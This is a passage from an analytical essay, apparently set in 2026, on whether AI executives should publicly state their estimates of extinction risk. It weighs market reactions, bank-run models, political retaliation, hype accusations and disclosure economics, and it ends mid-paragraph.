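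A slowdown in AI development explains this pattern better. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that a slowdown would hurt chip suppliers far more than the large cloud companies that buy the chips. If progress slowed, he predicted, the cloud companies would "all stop building data centers" and profit from their existing ones. Software companies had lost value earlier in the year because investors feared competition from AI, so slower progress would help them too. David Royal, the chief investment officer at Thrivent, said in CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* that markets were trying to work out the pace of development.

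The investor Michael Burry had another explanation, calling the warnings "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth", according to Reuters' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). Any investors who agreed with him may have sold chip stocks because they expected weaker demand for AI, whether or not there was a safety problem.

The recovery a week later also suggests that investors cared mostly about spending. On September 21, they bought chip stocks again without needing to hear that AI had become safer, and they pointed to signs that companies were still spending more on AI despite the warnings. Oil prices and bond yields also fell that day, which may have contributed to the rebound.

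Someone who correctly bets on extinction can't collect the winnings, so even a worried investor has little reason to sell. An executive's estimate could therefore be well founded and still have almost no effect on prices. A small market reaction wouldn't show that investors think extinction is unlikely.

### Trading after earlier estimates

Days when someone gave an estimate without proposing a slowdown would be a better test. Amodei gave his 25 percent figure on September 17, 2025. Nvidia fell about 2.6 percent that day, but there was also news that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies to stop buying one of its chips, and the Federal Reserve cut interest rates that afternoon. The next day, the S&P 500 closed at a record and Nvidia rose 3.5 percent after announcing a $5 billion investment in Intel. If Amodei's remark had any effect, it was too small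 to distinguish from the effects of the other news.

The market effect of Coxon's and Hubinger's posts of September 8 and 9, 2026 is harder to assess because investors learned of them over several days. Mint says chip stocks rallied briefly on Friday, September 11, three days after Coxon's post. RTTNews describes the chip index's close on Monday as its lowest in well over a month, so any earlier losses after the posts had left the index above Monday's close. Reuters mentions Coxon's resignation as background to Monday's fall but attributes the sell-off to the industry leaders' warnings.

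This comparison modestly supports the idea that risk estimates alone don't cause large sell-offs. It can't rule out an effect of 1 or 2 percent, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if a chief executive announced a 50 percent chance of extinction within five years. Investors also had less reason to think that Coxon's and Hubinger's fears would change anyone's spending, because neither ran a company. An executive who gives a frightening estimate may lead investors to expect a slowdown even if she doesn't ask for one.

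### Who loses when a price falls

Suppose a share in an AI company trades at $100, but would trade at $90 if everyone knew what its chief executive believes about the risk. Bob plans to sell his share to Alice. Bob loses $10 if the executive speaks before the sale, and Alice loses it if the executive speaks afterward. Silence before the sale shifts the loss to Alice, who could have avoided it, rather than preventing it. The longer the executive waits, the more buyers overpay.

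Bob, the seller, has no right to have Alice, the buyer, cover his loss. He may be a sympathetic figure, such as a teacher about to retire, and CBS News notes that a large fall in technology stocks could shrink Americans' retirement accounts. But younger workers with such accounts buy shares every payday, which puts them in Alice's position. When a company sells new shares, it is in Bob's position, so a chief executive who stayed silent would be protecting her own side of the sale.

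A fall in share prices can also harm people who own no shares. AI companies would find it harder to raise money, and some would cancel data centers and lay off workers. Steve Sosnick of Interactive Brokers told Reuters that a rethink of AI spending would have "ramifications for the economy". This wider harm is a stronger reason for silence than shareholders' losses, but it is justified to the extent that companies were building too much because investors underestimated the danger. If investors overreact instead, other people can buy the shares cheaply, and the price should recover.

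Executives already make remarks that may move prices. On October 12, Hock Tan, who runs the chipmaker Broadcom, warned that a shortage of capital could hold back AI construction more than a shortage of chips, and compared many AI investors to gamblers in a casino. The chip index fell about 2.6 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as tech shares slide* (2026), although it had already been falling for three sessions. If Tan may warn investors that they could lose money, it is hard to see why possible market effects should stop another executive from warning the public about deadly risks.

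### How fear can destroy a sound bank

A bank run is the best counterexample, because fear alone can cause a loss that would not otherwise have happened. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained how in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). In their model, a bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and invests the money in long-term projects that pay well only if nobody interrupts them.

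In a hypothetical example, 100 customers each deposit $100 in a bank. The bank invests the $10,000 in projects that double the money after two years but return only the original sum if the bank ends them after one. It promises $128 to anyone who withdraws after the first year. If 25 customers need their money then, the bank pays them $3,200 and leaves $6,800 invested. That grows to $13,600, so the other 75 customers get about $181 each.

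Suppose everyone expects everyone else to withdraw after one year. The bank owes $12,800 but can raise only $10,000, enough to pay the first 78 people in line. A customer who would happily have waited for $181 now has to hurry or risk getting nothing. The bank fails because people stopped trusting it, though it was sound until then. Even a false rumor could start the run if people believed others would act on it.

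Silence can sometimes be justified in these circumstances. The Federal Reserve waits about two years before naming the banks that borrow from its emergency lending program, because the news could frighten their depositors. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank contributed to a run on itself by announcing a $1.8 billion loss on bonds and a plan to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that. Unlike the healthy bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model, though, Silicon Valley Bank had real losses.

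### Whether AI investment is vulnerable to a run

A company's shareholders can't start this kind of run. Someone who sells an Nvidia share gets the money from the buyer, and Nvidia keeps its cash, chip designs and customers. Its share price can halve in a day without forcing it to cancel a project.

Debt fits the model more closely. CoreWeave rents out computing power from Nvidia chips, and it has borrowed about $50 billion, mostly to expand faster than its income would allow. In October 2026, the yield on its bonds due in 2031 passed 16 percent, a sign that investors doubted they would be repaid. CNA's *CoreWeave's slump puts spotlight on debt behind AI boom* reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63 percent chance of default within five years, up from about 30 percent a year earlier. If lenders demand higher interest because they expect a default, the added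 cost makes a default more likely.

But unlike depositors, bondholders can't all demand their money tomorrow. They have to wait until the bonds come due, which gives CoreWeave time to cut spending, sell assets or find new lenders. Nvidia has also agreed that, until April 2032, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell. That works a little like deposit insurance, since it gives lenders less reason to worry about what other people do. If CoreWeave still failed, another company could buy and run its data centers.

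Lenders also had good reasons to doubt the company. Analysts expected CoreWeave to lose $2.13 billion in 2026, and the research firm Gartner said about 80 percent of companies like it could shut down by 2030. CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told employees that signed contracts more than covered its debts and that markets can "misunderstand and act irrationally". He may be right, but the head of an unsound company would also have reason to say this.

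The October slump also began without any new estimate of extinction risk. Investors worried about borrowing costs and whether AI would earn enough to pay for the data centers. The Los Angeles Times article *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026) attributes months of swings in AI stocks to high prices, high interest rates and the prospect of tougher regulation after Democratic victories in the midterm elections. A financial system that depends on AI executives' silence about extinction risk would also be exposed to these shocks.

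A warning might still be enough to make a heavily indebted company fail. If it led to a real slowdown, CoreWeave's customers would need less computing power while its debts stayed the same. Its losses would then come from lower demand, unlike those of the sound bank in Diamond and Dybvig's model. The comparison would be much closer if ordinary banks had lent so much to AI companies that their depositors became frightened. Bank shares did fall on November 17 over worries about a pullback in AI spending, but federal insurance covers most ordinary depositors, so they have little reason to withdraw their money.

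### Timing and simultaneous release

An executive who worries about disorderly trading can choose when and how to speak. Amodei's essay appeared on a Saturday, so investors had more than a day to read it before the exchanges opened, though he may not have chosen the day for that reason. Publishing to everyone at once also keeps favored investors from selling before others hear the news, which Regulation FD is meant to prevent.

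An executive could also publish her estimate on a fixed date every year, such as the first Saturday in March, so that traders couldn't infer anything from the timing. She could promise not to sell her own shares in the month before. Several companies could publish on the same day, so that investors wouldn't single out the first to publish.

If she had evidence that her estimate might start a run on a particular lender, she could tell the Federal Reserve a few days before publishing, so that it could prepare emergency loans. During a banking crisis, she might reasonably wait a few weeks to publish.

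## Lost influence, political retaliation and the charge of hype

An executive could argue that her silence makes AI safer. If she gave a frank estimate of the risk, the government might punish her company, customers might leave for a quieter rival, or listeners might dismiss the warning as advertising. She would then have less power to reduce the danger. That loss would harm the people who are owed her estimate, so it could override her duty to disclose. But she would have to show that silence preserves her influence and that she would use it to make AI safer.

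### Punishment by the government

An executive's warning might offend officials, who could cancel contracts, open investigations or enforce rules more strictly against her company than against its rivals. The company would lose money, and officials might stop listening to its advice on safety.

Trump gave executives some reason to fear this on September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei published his essay. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things (Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). He also predicted that people who say AI will destroy the world would turn out to be working for people who don't have America's interests at heart (Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* reproduces the post). David Sacks has blamed the alarm on a well-funded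 "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company lists investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, so listing these doesn't mean Anthropic expects them. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to keep speaking out.

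The best evidence that speaking out can hurt an AI company comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic's executives said the label could cost the company billions of dollars, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

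Two courts disagreed about the government's motive. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Mondaq reports that she relied partly on an internal memo that cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason to raise its risk level. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic".

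On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold a related designation made under a different law. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy on AI policy. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

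Even if Judge Lin is right, her ruling gives executives only limited reason to stay silent about extinction, because the speech at issue concerned surveillance and weapons. A company that never mentioned extinction but publicly refused the same terms would probably have ended up in the same dispute.

The direct financial cost also looks small. Government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and 1 percent of that is about $330 million. A loss of billions would have to come mostly from private customers. Nolan notes that Anthropic expects the dispute might lead some of them to delay buying or demand extra contract protections.

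In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, and the company complied by disabling them for all its customers. The department later lifted the restrictions. The episode shows how much power officials have over an AI company, but it isn't evidence that they were punishing anyone's opinions.

Amodei might have avoided some of Trump's anger by staying silent, since Trump attacked the prediction of catastrophe as well as the calls for regulation. But Amodei didn't lose all access to Trump. The two had dinner later in September, Mint reports.

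An executive who stays silent under this pressure also lets the government decide what voters hear about a danger it is supposed to manage. Harm to her staff deserves more weight than lost contracts, because an engineer who is refused a visa didn't choose to give the interview. If she had evidence that officials were about to retaliate by refusing visas, she might reasonably wait to speak until they had decided the pending applications.

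### Losing ground to quieter rivals

Suppose two companies sell similar coding assistants, but only one company's chief executive says there is a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2050. A hospital might prefer to buy from the other company, and an engineer might prefer to work there. The candid company would fall behind, and a less careful company would lead the industry.

Anthropic's growth makes it unlikely that speaking openly about catastrophic risk does severe commercial damage. Its revenue rose from just over $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, according to the German article *Anthropic-IPO*. Amodei gave his 25 percent figure less than two weeks before the end of the earlier period, so customers had plenty of time to react to it. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, but it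 attributed this mainly to buying $5 billion of computing power at short notice and at high prices, which suggests that it was short of computing power rather than customers. Even Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses the warnings, bought Anthropic shares in a private placement alongside the IPO, The Tech Portal reports.

But one company's growth is weak evidence, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown if Amodei had kept quiet. If his warnings cost it a tenth of its sales, its nine-month revenue without them would have been 33.2 / 0.9, or about $36.9 billion, a rise of almost fifteenfold instead of about thirteenfold. When revenue grows that fast, several billion dollars in lost sales can easily go unnoticed.

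Anthropic may also be a special case. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried OpenAI wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. Customers may see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of care, but the same warnings from a company without that reputation might only frighten them. A company that lost its customers by being candid might also have gone out of business before anyone studied it. A better test would be to compare sales at several companies before and after their leaders gave estimates, and to ask customers who left why they did.

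Speaking openly about the risk could help or hurt staffing, because some engineers will avoid a company whose leader fears extinction, while others will leave one that seems to hide the danger. When Coxon resigned, he complained about softened wording. His posts also showed that customers can hear about the danger even if a company's executives stay silent.

### Influence that can't be used

Suppose an executive keeps her access to the White House by never mentioning extinction, and officials then ask her whether they should require safety tests for new models. She can explain why she thinks the tests are urgent and risk losing that access, or she can withhold her reasons, in which case the access has achieved nothing.

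An executive who keeps her influence by staying silent about catastrophic risk might still use it to argue for useful policies on other grounds. For example, she could talk only about foreign spies to persuade officials to require better security. But the officials would then design the rules to prevent theft, and those rules might do nothing to stop a dangerous model from escaping.

An executive can better defend her public silence if she is trying to persuade officials privately. In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter wasn't public, but it led Roosevelt to set up a committee on uranium. An official may also listen more calmly in a private meeting than after a television interview that embarrasses him.

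Szilard had less success when he asked for restraint. In May 1945, he urged James Byrnes, who was about to become secretary of state, to consider the danger of a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union, but Byrnes was not persuaded. Two cases can't establish a rule, but private appeals are probably more likely to persuade a government to build a weapon than to hold back. A president who sees the AI boom as a national triumph may need pressure from voters before he slows it down, and voters can't apply that pressure if executives warn only him.

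The defense also works only for an executive who warns officials in private. The public can't hear those conversations, but it can see some of what her company lobbies for. In 2024, Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest models. They may have had good objections, but a company that claims to be saving its influence for safety should be able to name safety laws it has supported.

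### Warnings that sound like advertising

Some critics think warnings of extinction are a way to sell AI. If listeners agree, they learn nothing about the danger from an executive's estimate, and she loses credibility for no benefit.

In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist and author Newport calls such warnings "doom trolling". He is criticizing Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI systems that build their successors. He compares it to Ford publishing a slick report that says its trucks may soon burst into flames, but that Ford can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that companies that believe their warnings should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that companies that don't are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

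Newport's dilemma leaves out an executive who sincerely fears AI but thinks less careful rivals would build it anyway. She may be wrong to continue, and Newport's Ford example makes her excuse look weak, but neither side of the dilemma gives her a reason to hide her belief. If she ought to stop building AI, staying silent while she continues makes her conduct worse.

His advice would also create a new way to mislead the public. He wants AI companies to behave like ordinary makers of consumer products and affirm that they don't intend to cause existential damage. An executive who privately puts the risk of extinction at 20 percent could truthfully say this, but listeners would conclude that she thinks extinction is unlikely.

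A reader replied to Newport that fossil-fuel companies knew in the 1970s that their business posed grave risks and hid them. Another reader answered that AI companies publicize such risks for the same purpose, to attract investment. If both are right, a profit motive can lead companies either to hide risks or to raise alarm about them, so critics can't tell from the motive alone whether an executive is exaggerating.

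Trump's criticism partly conflicts with the advertising theory. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Warnings are poor advertising if they lead to such laws, though a company that expected the laws never to pass could still profit from the warnings. Similarly, an executive who wants to stay silent can't easily claim both that candor would drive customers away and that everyone would see it as a sales pitch.

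Whether a warning is informative depends on who else would give it. Suppose listeners think an executive is equally likely to be deeply worried about AI or not. They believe that 80 percent of worried executives would issue a public warning, but that 60 percent of unworried ones would too, for publicity. After hearing a warning, they should put the chance that she is worried at

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57 percent

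That is only slightly above the 50 percent they started with. But if she stays silent, the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 33 percent

On these assumptions, a worried executive who stays silent to avoid being accused of hype leaves people with a less accurate idea of what she believes.

An executive who warns of catastrophe can be more convincing if she also does something that an unworried executive would rarely do. For example, she might delay a profitable model for six months because she fears losing control of it. If 30 percent of worried executives would do this but only 3 percent of unworried ones, listeners who first put the chance that she is worried at 50 percent should raise it to about 91 percent. An estimate that gives an outcome, a date and reasons is also harder to mistake for advertising than a vague remark about the end of the world.

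Other critics object to the attention such talk receives. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate, and that journalists too readily assume that people who build AI know best. Some critics add that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. However, the experiments measured individuals' worries, not how legislators and journalists divide their limited time. An executive can partly answer the objection by discussing her company's present harms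 in the same interview.

### Speaking together

Executives would lose less by speaking candidly if they did so at the same time. A politician would find it harder to punish a whole industry than one company, and customers would have fewer competitors that had stayed quiet to choose from.

The 2023 statement on extinction is the best-known attempt at a joint warning. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, signed it with hundreds of other researchers and executives, according to Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*. But Zuckerberg and Huang didn't sign, so the signatories still had some competitors who stayed quiet. The statement also didn't give a probability of extinction.

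Within a few days in September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk all publicly supported slower AI development. Altman wrote that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", which made it harder for customers to see Anthropic as the only worried company. Anthropic still drew more of the political backlash. Trump criticized industry leaders in general, but he also attacked Anthropic by name, perhaps because of his earlier dispute with the company.

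A joint statement could reveal more than the one in 2023 did:

| Form | Protection for each executive | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| One shared sentence | Strong | The signers take the danger seriously |
| Named estimates published on the same day | Moderate, since the highest figure will attract attention | What each executive believes |
| Anonymous estimates collected by an outside body | Strong, unless someone leaks the names | How much the leaders' estimates differ |

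Anonymous estimates of catastrophic risk would protect executives from retaliation, but a regulator wouldn't know which executive was most worried and so couldn't ask her why she keeps building AI. Named estimates are better for this kind of questioning, if enough executives will take part.

To avoid going first, each executive could give her estimate of the risk to an outside body that would publish nothing until enough others had given theirs. The body shouldn't require every executive to take part, because one mistaken refusal would then block publication. If each of five companies has an independent 16 percent chance of wrongly refusing, at least three will take part about 97 percent of the time. Real companies watch each other, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. Antitrust law might complicate an agreement to slow development, but it is less of an obstacle to publishing opinions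 together. An executive who says she would speak if her rivals did too has little reason to refuse this arrangement.

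## Candor about benefits and silence about risks

Asymmetric candor means speaking precisely and confidently about AI's benefits while being vague or silent about its catastrophic risks. Although nobody can observe an executive's motives directly, this asymmetry suggests that her stated reason for silence is a rationalization, because if she really followed that reason, she would be just as guarded about benefits. For example, if she won't estimate the chance of human extinction because nobody can predict the future of AI, she should be equally reluctant to predict when AI will cure cancer.

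The comparison works only for reasons for silence that apply to both benefits and risks. Uncertainty and the quiet period apply to both, but fear of causing panic applies only to risks, because the prospect of a cure doesn't cause panic.

The two statements should also be about equally uncertain matters. Next quarter's sales are easier to forecast than human extinction by 2050, so an executive who forecasts only sales hasn't failed the test. It is fairer to compare extinction forecasts with forecasts of dates for human-level AI, cures for all diseases, or economic growth rates decades from now, because nobody has a track record of predicting those either.

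### Paired statements

In a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches all the cognitive functions of the human brain, at about 50 percent by 2030. Fridman later asked for his p(doom), which Fridman described as the chance that human civilization destroys itself. Hassabis said he had no number because one would "imply a level of precision that is not there", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible".

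A wish to avoid false precision doesn't explain the difference, because Hassabis signaled that his AGI estimate was rough by saying "sort of 50%" and could have done the same for catastrophe. In an earlier interview he gave another reason, that Geoffrey Hinton disagrees about the danger with Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses it (*Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*). But experts also disagree about when AGI will arrive. Hassabis has made hedged predictions about benefits too, telling CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might end disease within about a decade.

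Hassabis told Fridman that research on the risks probably needs ten times more effort, so he wasn't hiding the danger. An early date for AGI isn't purely good news either, because it could bring the danger closer. His reasoning is weakest when he concludes from the uncertainty that "cautious optimism" is the only rational way to proceed. Whether it is rational to proceed depends on the size of the risk. Many people might agree with him if the chance of extinction were 1 in 1,000, but few would if it were 1 in 3.

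Altman's statements are harder to classify. On July 30, 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked him how likely AI is to wipe out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called the chance "very low" but wouldn't give a number or a range. He was also skeptical of Musk's prediction that AI will make money irrelevant within ten years, so he was somewhat cautious about good news too. In September he told *Fortune* that AI could eventually contribute to cures for all diseases, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*, but he doesn't seem to have given a date or probability.

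Altman is less even-handed when he moves between alarming and reassuring claims about the same risk. Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year* (2026) reports that he said in the *Fortune* interview that he didn't know how anyone could arrive at a 10 percent estimate of extinction by the end of the decade. According to Mint, he also said that OpenAI hadn't taken a risk that large. These remarks are consistent if he believes the risk is below 10 percent but doesn't know how far below. But in that case he could have told the reporter on Capitol Hill that it was "below 10 percent".

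Amodei passed the test in September 2025, when he gave a 25 percent chance of things going really badly and a 75 percent chance of things going really well. His record is otherwise mixed. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on AI's benefits, describes what could happen if things go right, which fits his later preference for discussing separate paths. But he gave numbers for that path, suggesting that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years and describing economic growth of 20 percent a year in developing countries as a dream scenario. He gave Cooper no comparable figures for the wrong path. He has given figures for other bad news, though, warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

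| Speaker | Progress or benefits | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, 2025 | About a 50% chance of AGI by 2030 | "Probably non-negligible"; no number | Fails on precision |
| Altman, 2026 | AI could eventually help cure all diseases | "Very low"; no number or range | Mixed |
| Amodei, 2025 | 75% chance of things going really well | 25% chance of things going really badly | Passes |
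| Amodei, 2024 and 2026 | Decades of biology in 5 to 10 years, if things go right | Higher on the wrong path; no number | Mixed |
| Musk | Money irrelevant within ten years | Up to 20%; no period | Passes, though only the good news has a date |
| Huang, 2026 | Development should go "as fast as we can" | 0% chance of the world ending by 2030 | No sign of holding back |

Huang, quoted in the table from Hindustan Times, is as definite about the danger as anyone, putting its probability at zero. Taken literally, that means no evidence could change his mind, because under Bayes' rule a person updates a belief by multiplying its prior odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero times anything is zero. He probably means that the risk is too small to worry about. But one in a thousand and one in a billion might both seem that small, and with 8 billion people alive, the first amounts to 8 million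 expected deaths and the second to 8.

### How to audit executives fairly

These pairs are only examples. A critic who searches through enough interviews could probably find asymmetric statements by almost anyone. A fair audit would set its rules before looking at the answers:

1. **Sample:** Collect every interview longer than ten minutes that each chief executive gave over two years, including friendly podcasts and hostile hearings.
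2. **Coding:** Score each answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a number, with an extra point for a deadline. Two people should score each answer separately, with the outcome blanked out so that their opinions about AI don't affect the score.
3. **Matching:** Ask independent forecasters how hard each outcome is to predict, and compare only outcomes of similar difficulty.
4. **Equal prompting:** Compare answers to equally direct questions, and analyze volunteered remarks separately.

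Accounting for how often executives are asked about benefits and about risks can greatly change the result. Suppose interviewers ask an executive for the probability of some benefit 40 times, and she gives a number 20 times. They ask her for the probability of catastrophe 8 times, and she gives a number twice. She has given ten times as many numbers about benefits, but her rate of answering is only twice as high, at 50 percent against 25 percent. With only eight questions about catastrophe, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

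A journalist could run an even better experiment by asking every chief executive for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2050 and the probability that it doubles the human lifespan by 2050, asking the two questions in random order.

Nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind. Existing research covers company documents instead. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched 539 documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of 24 AI risks. A language model coded the passages, and people checked the classifications. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company acknowledged dangerous capabilities or the competitive pressure to put speed ahead of safety, which experts had ranked among the most severe risks.

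So companies discuss some AI risks much more readily than others. But Saeri and colleagues didn't code claims about benefits, and their sample left out companies that weren't publicly traded in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) is a similar analysis of US companies' annual reports, in which researchers examined 444 sentences by hand. Lawyers review annual reports closely, so the reports are a poor guide to how a chief executive talks in an interview.

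### What silence should reveal

Listeners can sometimes infer an executive's belief from her refusal to state it. In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why sellers who can prove the quality of their goods should end up revealing it, even if the law doesn't require them to.

Suppose there are four equally common types of executive, who put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 1, 5, 10 and 25 percent. Each wants the public to think the risk is low. If all of them stay silent, the public can only assume the average:

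(1 + 5 + 10 + 25) / 4 = 10.25 percent

The executives at 1, 5 and 10 percent would all look less worried if they gave their real estimates, although for the one at 10 percent the difference would be only a quarter of a percentage point. Once they have spoken, the public knows that anyone still silent must be at 25 percent. Economists call this process unraveling.

If executives wanted the risk to look high, for example because warnings attracted investors, the process would run in reverse, and people would come to take silence to mean a risk of 1 percent.

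The argument assumes that executives can't lie, but one who privately put the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent could say 1 percent, because nobody can check what she believes. Laws against misleading statements make such a lie riskier, but they don't cover everything she might say. The argument also assumes that the public knows she has an estimate and that sharing it has no downside for her.

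### "I have no number"

The accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can keep bad news hidden if the audience doesn't know whether they have any news. Suppose half of all executives have formed no estimate, and the public treats the risk in their case as average, at 10.25 percent. The rest are divided equally among the four estimates, so one executive in eight is at 25 percent. If she and those without an estimate are the only ones who stay silent, the public should associate silence with a risk of

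(0.5 × 10.25 + 0.125 × 25) / (0.5 + 0.125) = 13.2 percent

The executive at 10 percent still does better by speaking. But silence now makes the one at 25 percent seem only about half as worried as she is, so she has good reason not to speak. Four-fifths of the silent executives have no estimate, and listeners can't tell them from the fifth who do. If only a tenth of all executives lacked an estimate, listeners would infer a risk of about 20 percent from silence, and she would gain much less from it.

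Some people who say "I have no number" are sincere. Wolfe's claim not to know his probabilities is credible partly because he volunteered that he was frightened. Hassabis and Altman may also have no exact figure, but "probably non-negligible" and "very low" are rough estimates. An interviewer could ask whether the risk is above 1 in 1,000, and then whether it is above 1 in 10. Someone who can answer both questions can give a range.

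Another accounting researcher, Robert Verrecchia, had shown in 1983 that the unraveling can also stop when speaking harms the speaker. Suppose that lawsuits and political retaliation would hurt an executive who speaks as much as seeming 8 percentage points more worried. If everyone starts out silent, the executive at 1 percent gains 9.25 points by speaking, which outweighs the harm, so she speaks. The average among the other three is 13.3 percent, so the executive at 5 percent gains 8.3 points and speaks too. The average among the last two is 17.5 percent, so the executive at 10 percent would gain only 7.5 points. She stays silent, along with the one at 25 percent.

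The public then can't tell those two executives apart. But if people assumed that anyone silent put the risk at 25 percent, the executive who put it at 10 percent would speak despite the drawbacks, because doing so would lower the figure people attribute to her by 15 points. How much an executive can hide therefore depends partly on how suspicious her audience is.

### How people interpret silence

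People tend not to be suspicious enough of silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) had 324 participants play a game in which a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and a receiver had to guess it. Before the guess, the sender could reveal the number or say nothing, but couldn't lie. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate.

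In theory, every sender with a 2 or higher should reveal it. In the experiment, senders revealed more than 90 percent of the 4s and 5s, but only 44.5 percent of the 2s and 11 percent of the 1s. Hiding a 2 was profitable because receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent. In a version with numbers up to 10, the hidden numbers averaged 2.6, but receivers' guesses averaged 3.4. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't improve the guesses. People who hid low numbers as senders often failed to suspect others of doing the same.

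Players did eventually behave as the theory predicts when they learned the secret number after every round and switched roles. The public, by contrast, rarely finds out what a silent AI executive believed. But Americans' low trust in AI leaders suggests that some people may interpret silence harshly. Journalists could help by reporting when an executive declines to give a probability and quoting her predictions about benefits alongside the refusal.

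### Withheld bad news and convenient ignorance

Company managers seem to hold back bad news. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009) reasoned that if managers release good news quickly but save up bad news, each bad announcement should contain more that investors haven't already heard. Share prices should therefore fall more after bad announcements than they rise after good ones. They found this pattern, although it could instead arise because investors react more strongly to losses.

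Researchers can't observe the bad news managers withhold, and earlier studies disagreed about whether managers withhold much. Bao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Do managers disclose or withhold bad news?*, used unexplained short selling (bets that a share price will fall) as a sign of hidden bad news. They found that managers generally withheld it, especially when they had stronger incentives to support the share price. A higher risk of lawsuits made managers less inclined to do so, which counts against fear of litigation as an excuse for silence.

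Managers may also wait to disclose risks until others do. *Peter DeMarzo* (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012) describes research suggesting that executives report good news promptly but hold bad news until other bad news arrives. Musk and Altman supported a slowdown after Amodei called for one, which fits this pattern, but they may simply have been responding to events.

These studies concern ordinary business news, such as disappointing profits, which usually comes out in later financial accounts. An executive's estimate of extinction risk won't appear in any future accounts, so she could hide it for much longer.

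People can also protect their interests by avoiding information. In an experiment published in 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang asked students to choose between two payments. One gave the student $6 and a stranger $1, and the other gave each of them $5. About three-quarters of the students chose the equal split.

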